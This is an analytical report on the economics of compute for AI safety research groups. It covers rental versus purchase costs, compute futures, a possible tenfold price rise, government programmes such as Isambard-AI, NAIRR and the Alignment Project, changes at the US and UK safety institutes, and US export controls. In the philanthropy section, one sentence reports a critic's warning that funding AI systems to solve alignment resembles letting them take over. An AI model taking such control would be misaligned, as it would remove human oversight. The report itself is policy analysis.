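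A long minimum contract can cost far more than a high hourly rate. If the group had to rent its 64 chips for three years at $2.74 per chip per hour, it would owe $4.6 million, perhaps $1.4 million upfront, for $40,000 worth of work. Paying Amazon twice the market rate for ten days would cost less.

### When buying is cheaper than renting

A group that expects to use chips for years can compare the two options with one rule. It should buy if

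(purchase price / service hours + running cost per hour) / share of hours used < rental price per hour

"Service hours" are all the hours from installation until the chip is no longer worth running. The owner pays for all of them, including idle ones, so the cost of an hour of actual work is the cost per service hour divided by the share of hours used.

The purchase price of an H100 varies with the size of the order. At an assumed $35,000, including the chip's share of the server and network, the purchase price comes to $1.00 an hour over four years, or 35,040 hours. Power, space, repairs and a share of an engineer's time add an assumed $0.60 an hour, for a total of $1.60. If the chip is worth running for only two years, the total is $2.60.

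| Share of hours used | Cost per used hour, four-year life | Cost per used hour, two-year life | Rental price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2.00 | $3.25 | $2.74 |
| 30% | $5.33 | $8.67 | $2.74 |

Buying chips that last four years is cheaper than renting if the group keeps them busy more than 58% of the time. If the chips last only two years, the group would have to keep them busy 95% of the time, which few research groups could do. If rents rose by 60%, the four-year threshold would fall to 37%, and after a tenfold rise it would be 6%.

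These assumptions suit a fairly large cluster. IntuitionLabs puts the cost of owning higher, at $2.60 to $2.90 per used hour with 80% to 90% use, which would leave almost no advantage over renting. If a group with 34 chips hired its own engineer for $200,000 a year, the salary would add $0.67 to the hourly cost of each chip, enough to make renting cheaper even at 80% use. Spread over 256 chips, the same salary would add $0.09. Borrowing would raise the cost further. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that lenders charged between 5.75% and 8.5% on most of the debt for a five-year lease of Google chips to Anthropic. A small nonprofit would probably pay more.

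Groups also tend to overestimate how much they will use their chips. TechRadar cites an analysis of about 23,000 cloud clusters that found average GPU use of 5%. The article's author works for a company that sells spare capacity, and commercial customers often hold chips in reserve for busy days, so a research cluster should do better. But its chips may be mostly idle during the weeks researchers spend preparing data or writing papers.

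The rule changes when the alternative to buying is a reservation, because a tenant also pays for a reserved chip's idle hours. The share of hours used then affects both costs equally, so the comparison is $1.60 for a purchased chip with a four-year life against $2.74 for a reserved one. Buying is therefore more attractive when hosts insist on three-year contracts. A reservation still needs less money upfront, and the host bears the risk of obsolescence after the term.

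Chips have held their value better than most people expected. Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for every GPU it tracked were 9% to 143% above what they would have been if the chips had lost value steadily over six years. In April, customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, according to SemiAnalysis. A safety group could still find its chips obsolete sooner than a commercial host would, because the newest open-weight models keep getting bigger. A set of H100s that can train a 7-billion-parameter model may be too small to hold them.

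### Protection against higher prices

Besides reserving or buying chips, a group or its funder could hedge with futures or hold shares in companies that profit from demand for chips. These options work differently in a crash.

| Protection | If rents rise | Does it supply chips? | If rents crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reservation | The group's price stays the same | Yes, if the host keeps to the contract | The group keeps paying the old price |
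| Owned chips | Costs stay the same and resale value rises | Yes | The chips still work but lose resale value |
| Compute futures | The gain offsets the higher rent | No | The loss cancels the saving on rent |
| Shares in AI and chip companies | The shares may rise too | No | The shares probably fall |

A futures contract fixes a price for a later date. The buyer receives the difference if the market price is higher on that date and pays it if the price is lower. CME Group (2026), the largest American derivatives exchange, announced in August that it would launch futures on H100 and B200 rents on 5 October. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, and CME Group planned to list contracts up to 36 months ahead. The training run needs 14,600 GPU-hours, or 20 contracts. If the research group bought them at $2.74 per GPU-hour and the price rose by 60%, it would gain about $24,000,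 which would cover the increase in its rent.

The launch was delayed. In August the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), barred exchanges from listing compute derivatives until it had finished a public consultation (Hedgeweek, *Hedge funds eye compute futures as brokers prepare for AI derivatives market*). It then extended its review of CME's contracts to 9 November (Sachwert Magazin, *Die Milliardenfrage hinter dem KI-Rohstoff Rechenleistung*). By the end of October it had received more than 100 responses and was still considering its approach (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

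Compute futures now trade in Europe. On 3 December, Compute Desk (2026), which publishes GPU rental prices, announced that a venue regulated in Cyprus had listed contracts based on its prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. Only professional participants admitted as members can trade them. A small nonprofit is unlikely to qualify, though a large funder might be able to hedge for several groups.

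Even a funder that could buy futures would get an imperfect hedge. The contracts pay in cash, which doesn't help a group that can't find any chips. They also follow an index, and a group's rent may move differently. CME's index covers on-demand prices at smaller cloud companies, as CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* explains, while Compute Desk's covers bulk reservations. Suppose the group rents from Amazon at $5.97 an hour and both Amazon's price and the index rise by 60%. Its rent goes up by $3.58 an hour, but its futures pay only $1.64, less than half the increase. An exchange also normally demands cash from the buyer whenever the price falls, so the group would need reserves to keep the hedge.

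The market for compute derivatives may not last. Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية* compares it to a 1999 attempt to trade internet bandwidth. Traders struggled to agree on a standard unit because reliability and quality varied so much, and the market collapsed along with its main backer, Enron. Chips also vary, so an hour on an H100 can't replace an hour on a B200.

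For most safety groups, the best protection is a fixed-price reservation that lasts as long as the project, because it secures both the price and the chips. It works only if the host can't easily cancel, since a host gains most from cancelling when prices have risen.

### What a crash would do

Prices can fall as much as they have risen. According to Al Bayan, the hourly rent for an H100 fell from $8 in early 2024 to under $2 in late 2025.

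Suppose the price dropped from $2.74 to $1.70, its level in October 2025. A group that had reserved 34 chips at the old price would pay about $310,000 a year more than a newcomer. If its host went bankrupt, it could also lose its prepaid rent. A group that owned its chips and used them 80% of the time would pay $2.00 for computing it could now rent for $1.70, but its machines would still run. The buyer of 20 futures contracts would lose about $15,000 on them and save the same amount on rent.

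Shares are harder to judge, and they matter most because many AI safety funders hold much of their wealth in AI companies. One published estimate of the money available for AI safety philanthropy is almost $100 billion, most of it from Anthropic, while another person estimated about $40 billion. The whole field currently spends about $1 billion a year. An AI boom would raise both the price of compute and the value of these donors' shares, so their wealth partly hedges against higher compute rents.

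The hedge doesn't protect the part of a budget that isn't spent on compute. For example, a funder might hold $1 million in AI shares to support a group that spends half its money on salaries and half on chips. If the shares halve in value while compute gets 38% cheaper, the remaining $500,000 covers the salaries but leaves nothing for chips.

Rents and shares can also move in opposite directions. In October 2026 Nvidia's shares fell by 7.6%, even though chip rents had risen strongly during the year. Asianet Newsable reported that CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out GPUs, were among the hardest hit because investors were worried about their debts. SemiAnalysis had noted in April that rents were climbing while these companies' shares were near their lowest prices of the previous 6 to 12 months. A funder could therefore face high chip rents just when its portfolio has lost value. To guard against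 this, it should hold enough cash or short-term government bonds to cover at least the salaries and rent it has already promised. Some donors can't do this yet, because Anthropic's staff and early investors probably can't sell freely until about six months after its November share sale.

### Why compute could become ten times dearer

The tenfold price in the training budget comes from an argument by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, while the leading developers' compute has been growing about threefold. If both trends continued for another year, each chip would have to bring in 3.3 times as much revenue.

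Developers could get some of that by using more of their chips to serve customers, but they want to keep chips free for training better models. They could also keep the extra revenue as profit. Patel thinks Anthropic's margin on its Fable model is probably above 80%, so compute takes less than 20% of its revenue. If chip prices stayed the same, that share would fall to 6% and the margin would reach 94%, which Patel finds hard to believe. So a good part of the extra revenue would probably go to the owners of the chips as developers bid against one another.

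If all of the gain went to the owners of compute, rents would rise 3.3-fold in one year and 11-fold in two. Rents would therefore rise tenfold this way only if extraordinary growth continued for two more years and hardly any of the gain went to the developers.

Patel also estimates that if an AI system as good as a human software engineer could run on a single H100, the chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current salaries. That is about $28.50 an hour, or ten times the October price. Some large customers already pay well above the market rate. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, or about $11.20 per GPU-hour, roughly twice the spot price.

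Manufacturers would find it hard to respond to a shortage. Patel breaks the threefold annual growth in compute into three factors: better chips (1.4 times), new factories (1.2 times) and AI companies taking over production capacity from phones and other devices (1.8 times). Scarce lithography machines will limit factory growth until at least 2030. By the end of 2027, AI will be using about 86% of the most advanced of these production lines, leaving little to take over. Without the third factor, compute would grow only about 1.7-fold a year.

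Predictions of scarcity have often been wrong. Patel recalls the economist Julian Simon's bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected a set of metals to become more expensive during the 1980s. Ehrlich lost, although he would have won in some other decades. Patel thinks chip supply responds to demand much more slowly than mining does, but expects compute to become cheap again eventually.

Readers raised other objections. One pointed out that AI can replace a programmer's whole job but can't speed up a clinical trial in the same way. Once coding agents are common, this reader said, an H100's value might fall from $250,000 a year to $50,000. That would still be twice the October price. Another reader argued that Chinese open-weight models would undercut the developers. That competition would certainly limit developers' profits, but open-weight models need chips too, so it might not lower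 chip rents by much.

On this argument, a large price rise is plausible, though not necessarily the most likely outcome, and a funder should check whether its plans could survive one. A group that loses access to closed models could fall back on running Kimi K3 on 64 chips. A year of this costs about $1.5 million at the October price and would cost about $15 million if the price rose tenfold. Higher prices also make less efficient models worse value, because they need more chip time to reach the same result. A price shock could therefore push safety groups back towards the developers' best closed models.

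### Spending now or saving for AI labour

Some large donors wonder whether to buy much compute for safety research now. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, an informal conversation about early-stage research, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that most philanthropic money should be saved until the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and progress becomes much faster.

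They argue that a donor who takes this prospect seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because the market hasn't priced it in. They also expect money to be easier to use once AI can fully replace human researchers. A charity today can grow only as fast as it can hire and train good people, but a donor could then direct many AI researchers to work on interpretability or defences against engineered diseases.

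If compute becomes more expensive in the meantime, some of the gain from waiting disappears. A dollar that grows tenfold while rents also rise tenfold buys the same number of GPU-hours. If it grows a hundredfold against the same rise in rents, it buys ten times as many. Each hour should also produce more research because the models will be better, so waiting could still be worthwhile even if investments only keep pace with rents. But the donor would have to hold the right investments and find chips to rent when demand is high.

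MacAskill and Davidson discuss several objections themselves. New donors may crowd out old ones, fast spending may attract grifters, and a donor's values may drift over years of saving. MacAskill also worries that giving away large sums well may require a long series of real-world lessons that AI labour cannot shorten.

Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the proposal outright. In his view, by the time the money is withdrawn, either humanity will already have lost, or funding will be plentiful and the best opportunities to influence events will have passed. He also objected that investing in AI companies makes the problem arrive sooner.

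Another reply focused on competition between donors. Most people who expect an intelligence explosion already own AI shares, so their wealth will grow along with everyone else's. Suppose a donor can give $1 billion this year, which is half of all funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the $10 billion may be 1% of the trillion dollars a year that other donors can then give. This argument assumes that a donation's effect depends on its share of the total, which may not hold if AI labour lets far more money be used productively. The same reply warned that handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve alignment looks a lot like letting them take over.

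The two sides agree more about what to do with money now than this suggests. MacAskill still sees opportunities worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year and thinks the best are those that let donors give more, and more effectively, later. His critics want to fund new organisations now for much the same reason, since an organisation needs years to find good projects and earn trust. They disagree about how much to give now. According to the critics, MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give 5% of its philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while they would give 30% to 50%. Part of the gap arises because MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are, so money that could improve them later is worth keeping, while the critics put more weight on humanity surviving at all.

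For a small safety group, the arguments mostly favour spending on compute now. MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and a cluster of 34 chips costs well under $1 million a year at October's price. A large donor could reasonably invest part of its compute money for later, but it would then need groups that know how to run research with AI labour and hosts willing to rent to them. It can help develop both now by funding modest projects on rented chips, and increase the budget if the models become good enough.

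## Using government compute

A research group that wins time on a government computer pays nothing per hour, so higher rental prices don't shrink its project. But it has to apply, usually with work that fits the government's priorities, and its time ends on a fixed date. Some public compute comes from machines a government has paid for, and the rest is commercial compute that a government buys, or persuades companies to donate, for researchers.

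### Applying for time on Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, is a good example of how the process works. According to *The Isambards* (Williams, 2025), it has 5,280 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines a CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency, handles applications. Its *AI open access call* (2026) offered 8 million GPU-hours, about 17% of what the machine could supply in a year. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours for use over 6 or 12 months. Applications closed on 17 July and the first projects could start on 24 August, which is quick for a public grant. Awards included no money for salaries.

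Applicants review one another's proposals. Each rates up to five from a separate pool, so that a harsh score can't improve the reviewer's own ranking. UKRI rejects the application of anyone who misses the reviewing deadline. It then sorts the proposals into three tiers and gives hours to the top tier first, then to the middle tier until the hours run out, with a partial lottery where necessary. A team from UKRI and the business department makes the final decision.

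The lottery gives officials less room to favour a friend or punish a critic. But the government also chooses the call's subjects, which matters more to a safety group. The 2026 subjects were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medical research and quantum technology. AI safety wasn't among them, and reviewers score each proposal on how well it fits the listed subjects. A safety group could present a new interpretability method as a novel algorithm for scientific discovery, but its reviewers might be materials scientists.

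A nonprofit that doesn't count as a research organisation also can't apply to do fundamental research. It can propose a feasibility study or industrial research, but then the compute can make up at most 70% of a small organisation's eligible project costs. If officials valued the smallest award at $137,000, the October rental price of 50,000 H100-hours, the nonprofit would have to show about $59,000 of its own spending.

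Successful applicants accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*. They can use the machine only for the project they described, can't use it commercially and must make their results freely available. The university claims no rights over the results and doesn't ask to approve papers, so its terms are much better than those in OpenAI's 2025 contracts with outside testers.

The duty to publish can still cause problems for safety researchers. A group that finds an easy way to strip a model's safeguards may want to warn developers privately first, but the main terms contain no exception for dangerous results. The group should agree in writing with UKRI, before the project starts, on what it may hold back. Under the grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, UKRI also makes the contents of funded proposals public and has to answer freedom of information requests, subject to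 exemptions. A developer could therefore learn of a group's plan to investigate it.

UKRI and the business department can pause a project to make room for high-priority work or "urgent national requirements", though they promise as much notice as possible. The university can suspend users if it or UKRI thinks they are breaking the terms. Those terms forbid sending malicious software and using the machine for abusive or offensive purposes, and a red team's work may look like either. The university keeps no backups of users' data and in most cases limits its liability to £1,000, so a group on a free public machine needs a second copy of its work as much as a commercial tenant does.

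### The main programmes in late 2026

Isambard-AI is part of the UK's AI Research Resource, and so is Zenith, a machine at the University of Cambridge that launched in June 2026. Besides the open access call, UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes a route for newcomers called Gateway. UKRI also runs a route for small businesses, and startups can apply through Sovereign AI, a government programme that backs British AI companies. The last column of the table shows what the hours would have cost at October's price of $2.74 per H100-hour.

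| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours per project | Rough value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK-based researchers in any sector | Up to 10,000, within 3 months | Up to $27,000 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK businesses | 20,000, within 3 months | $55,000 |
| Open access (closed) | UK-based researchers and AI developers | 50,000 to 1.4 million, over 6 or 12 months | $137,000 to $3.8 million |
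| Sovereign AI | UK startups the programme considers strategically significant | Up to 1 million | Up to $2.7 million |

A Gateway award would fall just short of the 14,600 GPU-hours needed for a 7-billion-parameter training run. The smallest open access award would cover three such runs, and the largest would run 160 chips for a year. A host university's own share can also be valuable. Williams reported in June 2025 that the government allocated most of Isambard-AI but that the University of Bristol had 5%, or 264 chips, which is slightly more than the CAIS cluster had at its peak.

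Demand for government compute far exceeds supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported more than 200 applications in three months, requesting over 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much, even running nonstop for these applicants alone. The total overstates what the startups need, since some would surely have asked for less if they had been paying. The government responded by doubling the startups' allocation, which will leave fewer hours for other users unless the extra hours come from new chips.

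The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) mostly connects researchers with other organisations' machines. The NSF, which leads it, counted 12 federal agencies and 27 private, nonprofit and philanthropic partners during the pilot. The partners included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026), so a researcher with a federal award may be using compute donated by an AI developer. Researchers at US universities and nonprofits can apply. When the pilot began in 2024, its priorities included safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which suited safety researchers better than the British list does.

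The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026. In September, the NSF set up a permanent operations centre to run the national portal, coordinate the suppliers and train users. Bruch (2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will get $35 million over five years to run the centre. That is $7 million a year, which would rent only about 290 H100s even if the centre had no staff to pay. Researchers will therefore still depend on what agencies and companies contribute. MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties have reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR in law. Without such a law, the NSF could shrink NAIRR in an ordinary budget round.

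The US Department of Energy has much larger machines. Frontier, in Tennessee, has about 37,600 AMD GPUs, and Aurora, near Chicago, has about 63,700 from Intel. An annual competition called INCITE distributes up to 60% of the time on them to researchers from any country, free if they publish their results. Awards often exceed a million GPU-hours. But applicants must show that their code can use a large part of the machine at once. Few safety projects can, because most consist of many small experiments.

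CalCompute, California's public computing cluster, is still a plan. SB 53, a state law from September 2025, provided for a consortium to design the cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The law makes safe AI one of the cluster's purposes, so the cluster could suit safety researchers unusually well, but the legislature would have to fund it.

The EU and its member states share supercomputers through a partnership called EuroHPC. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Grace Hopper chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. EuroHPC has also selected 19 "AI factories", centres that combine time on a supercomputer with technical help. Small companies can apply to them at any time, while academic scientists mostly compete in separate calls.

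Canada is spending C$705 million on a single public national facility and C$300 million on subsidies for using existing commercial providers, according to Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing. The subsidy suits a small safety group better because the group can keep its current software and host.

### New names and remits at the safety institutes

The UK and US governments set up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test frontier models, and both changed them in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February and said the institute would no longer work on societal issues such as bias and AI-fuelled disinformation. A minister told Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always prioritised (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The minister listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child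 sexual abuse, and said other government programmes would deal with bias.

The American institute changed more. In March 2025 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sent new terms to its research partners. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a republished WIRED report, the terms dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST wanted. They also removed references to labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin, and asked partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In June 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

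CAISI kept testing models but lost influence and then the ability to publish its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By November the center had been renamed again, with "Super Intelligence" in the new name, and still had no permanent head. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who said the center's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. CAISI's $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of the British institute's.

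A House committee unanimously advanced a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Britain has already increased its institute's funding, adding £120 million in the October 2026 budget, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports.

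### What changed for outside researchers

These decisions changed the institutes' own work much more than they changed outsiders' access to compute. NIST's 2025 terms applied to members of its research consortium, who contribute expertise, data or models to NIST and don't join to get compute. NIST has since also renamed the consortium, dropping "Safety", and added investment and "economically beneficial adoption" to its aims. Existing members NIST wants to keep must sign an amendment accepting the changes. A member that refuses would lose its place in discussions of how to measure AI systems, including those of a revived group on chemical and biological security, but could still apply to NAIRR, which the NSF runs separately.

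Researchers who study bias or disinformation lost a potential partner in both countries. Alignment researchers in Britain benefited, because the renamed institute launched a large grant programme for them five months later. American safety researchers have probably been hurt most by the end of CAISI's publications, since they can no longer check their own tests against its results. The drop in new NSF grants in 2025 may have hurt more applicants than the name changes did, but it affected all fields of science.

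In July 2026 the British government reorganised again, breaking up the department that had been responsible for both the AI Research Resource and the institute. *Machinery of Government changes*, an official fact sheet, announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister. The new business department now helps decide who gets time on Isambard-AI, so a safety project that the institute's staff think is important still depends on a different department for compute.

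### The Alignment Project

The UK institute's largest programme for outsiders is the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025. Its funding grew from £15 million to £27 million. AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7% of applicants, with grants averaging £450,000. Grantees include LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that is designing an AI system with as little agency as possible, and a team of economists who study how rules and incentives could control AI systems.

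The AI Security Institute controls the first stage of selection. Its researchers, acting as "research sponsors", judge short proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then spend about three or four weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor. Sponsors don't sit on the panel that assesses the full applications, and a selection board makes the final decisions. But *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, published by the institute, also lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria.

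The funders include frontier developers. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. The rules would let a developer favour work it finds useful and avoid paying for research that might embarrass it. Nothing in the published list indicates that any developer has done so, and the awards to mathematicians and economists suggest an interest in basic research. But outsiders can't check, because the institute doesn't publish which funder paid for each project or how each funder scored the rejected proposals.

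The programme's advisers have overlapping interests too. Bengio is one of them, and another, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The advisers guide the programme's overall direction, and the institute says it considers conflicts of interest when reviewing applications. The institute would offer more reassurance if it also published who stepped aside from which decisions.

The compute comes from Amazon and other commercial suppliers, not from Isambard-AI. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud credits at the launch, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now also mentions credits for model APIs. Researchers can therefore keep using ordinary commercial software and can ask for dedicated hardware for sensitive work. But a grantee who investigates Claude on Amazon's chips would be relying on one of Anthropic's largest suppliers and shareholders.

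The financial terms are hard on small organisations. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the programme normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on its progress. A nonprofit spending an average grant over a year would need at least £37,500 in reserve to cover the first month. It couldn't use the grant to buy chips that it mainly intended to keep after the project, so this kind of public money doesn't help a group become independent of its hosts. The agreement also ends if the lead researcher moves to another university.

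Recipients own their intellectual property, but the programme gets a free worldwide licence that it can pass to others, which could help a good safety method spread among developers. The institute decides on restrictions on publication case by case, depending on the type of project and who is funding it, and tells applicants to clarify the requirements with their funder before releasing results. Applicants should settle this before signing and ask whether any of the funding comes from a developer.

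When the institute announced the first grants in February 2026, it promised another round that summer. It later closed applications and said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A group that had hired staff hoping for a second grant would have had to find the money elsewhere, even though the institute's budget was growing.

### Accountability to voters

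Governments don't sell frontier models, so they should have less reason than developers to suppress evidence that a model is dangerous. Voters can also remove a government, and Parliament or Congress can question the officials who run its programmes. Isambard-AI's terms support part of this argument because they require researchers to publish and give the host no reason to fear a bad result.

Governments do have commercial interests, though. Britain invests in AI startups through its Sovereign AI Fund and wants to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia are partners in its AI Research Resource. AI developers are becoming partners too. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that a new British biosecurity initiative will get £165 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a project depends on those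 credits, its staff may hesitate to publish something that could make either company withdraw them.

Legislators can be slow to get answers. In September 2026 Byrne (2026), the chair of the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee, complained to the AI Security Institute's director that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite for almost two months. The letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, adds that the date the institute then offered fell during a parliamentary recess. In Washington, members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing, and it still hadn't resumed in November. The legislators at least made both problems public, which a private company's board would have been less likely to do.

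When government compute is accountable to elected politicians, an election can also change the research it supports. The Trump administration used its authority over NIST to change the agency's research terms and silence CAISI. Safety researchers who approve of a government's priorities today should expect a later government to have the same powers. A programme that allocates computing time through peer review at a research agency is therefore safer than one whose staff report to ministers or the White House, though the government still decides which subjects qualify.

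### How well the machines suit safety research

Traditional supercomputers run long simulations. Users submit a job, wait in a queue and collect the results, and the host tries to keep every processor busy. Safety researchers more often run a short experiment, look at the output and change something, so a day in the queue can delay them more than a slow chip would. Gilham (2024) recognised this in a presentation on Isambard-AI and recommended allowing interactive work, prioritising fast access over total use and respecting users' choice of software. Isambard-AI therefore suits safety research better than older machines do, but its usage quotas still make bursts of work harder than on a rented cluster.

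Adapting software to government hardware can take time. Isambard-AI's main processors use the Arm design found in phones, so researchers may have to rebuild software written for ordinary servers. Code that relies on Nvidia's programming tools needs more work to run on AMD's or Intel's GPUs. For a group with one engineer, a week of this work could take up a noticeable part of a three-month Gateway award. A bigger award would justify the effort, and Gateway is partly meant for testing software before applying for one.

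Public machines are most useful for training models from scratch and for experiments on open-weight models. Running Kimi K3 on 64 chips for a year would take about 561,000 GPU-hours, well within the largest open access award. But a public machine is poorly suited to a group that uses the model as a daily research assistant, because the group would need it whenever staff were working and UKRI has the right to pause access.

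A safety group can get more out of public compute by choosing an experiment with a clear end, such as training a set of small models on filtered data. It should test the software on rented chips while waiting for a decision on its application, and save checkpoints often enough to finish elsewhere if officials pause the project. It should not promise a funder results by a date that depends on winning the award. The funder could decide in advance whether to pay market rates for the experiment if the application fails.

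## Placing compute outside the United States

Isambard-AI is in Bristol, and British officials allocate its time, but its chips come from Nvidia, an American company. Most compute outside the United States has a similar American connection, so a safety group that moves abroad escapes only some US powers. Moving can also increase the group's exposure to export controls, which apply to foreign countries and foreign nationals.

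### What a border changes

Compute located outside the United States can still have an American operator, American chips or users who rely on American models, and some of the researchers may be American citizens. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) judge how much control a country has over its AI compute by the site, the operator and the chip maker, and find that the answer depends on which measure is used. A safety group also has to consider the models it relies on and its researchers' citizenship.

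| Feature of the placement | What the US government can do | Effect of moving the chips abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Site in the US | Search the building, seize machines, enforce court orders there | Removes this power |
| American operator | Order the company to hand over data or stop serving a customer | None, unless the operator changes too |
| American chips | Require a licence to export them, and sometimes to change their use | Brings export rules into play |
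| American model developer | Require a licence to give foreigners access to the model | None |
| Researchers who are foreign nationals | Treat giving them controlled technology as an export, even inside the US | None |

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two grounds on which governments claim authority over data centres. The territorial principle covers whatever happens inside a country's borders, and the nationality principle covers a country's citizens and companies wherever they are. The United States uses the nationality principle when it requires American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Such a claim gives a government control only if the company cooperates or the government can force it to. An American cloud company would probably comply with an order before contesting it, because its headquarters and most of its assets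 are in the United States.

American sanctions can cut off a person outside the United States from an American company's services. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, in 2025, he lost his Microsoft email account, the Associated Press reported. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. The court's location in The Hague didn't protect Khan's account, though a safety group is an unlikely target for sanctions.

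### Who operates the world's AI data centres

Hawkins and colleagues mapped the AI computing hubs of nine large cloud companies, which together had about 70% of the market. They found hubs in only 32 countries at the end of 2024. NZ Herald, in a story from the New York Times, gives the totals:

| Operators' home | AI computing hubs | Of which abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 | 63 |
| China | 39 | 19 |
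| Europe | 6 | not given |

American companies therefore ran at least 58% of the hubs outside the United States. The count does not weight hubs by size, and leaves out public supercomputers and the smaller companies that specialise in renting GPUs. A group that needs a few dozen chips has more choice than these figures suggest.

Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion, and weighted each project by its reported investment to account for size. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the value. Among projects with a reported AI use, American companies operated 27% of the projects and 56% of the value. Domestic companies had 11% of the total value and Chinese companies had 5%.

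The true American share may be higher, because 36% of the value is in projects with no identified operator. If those projects resemble the others, American companies operate three-quarters of the total. But the data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects, and include some data centres that may never be built. Information about China is also poor. A reasonable estimate is that the US government could reach about half of foreign capacity through the companies that operate it.

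Microsoft and Google have tried to reassure foreign customers that their data will stay in the customer's country, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed AI sovereignty products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. These products can give a country more control over its infrastructure and data, but they often only change how it depends on the supplier. For example, keeping data in Frankfurt protects it from a search in Virginia but doesn't stop a company in Seattle from closing the account.

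A group that wants to avoid American operators needs a host whose ultimate parent company isn't American. The European companies in the Oxford sample were Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. Their six hubs couldn't replace Amazon for a large business, but 34 chips is a small order.

### Export controls that follow the chips

Nearly all of these hosts run on chips that US export rules cover. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended US control over how hosts abroad use those chips, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they can't buy at home.

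The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or about 20 other places. The threshold equals about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule also applies to chips already in place. If a foreign data centre later starts serving such a company on that scale, its operator needs US authorisation, even if someone else imported the chips (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

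A safety group in London or Zurich will be well below the threshold, and running a Chinese open-weight model doesn't make it a Chinese company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that data centres in Europe can keep buying American chips for ordinary customers. The risk to the group comes from the host's other customers. A host that already supplies a Chinese company on a large scale has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it doesn't get one, BIS could restrict its future supplies, leaving every tenant with ageing machines. Before signing, a group should ask whether the host has such customers and what it has done about them.

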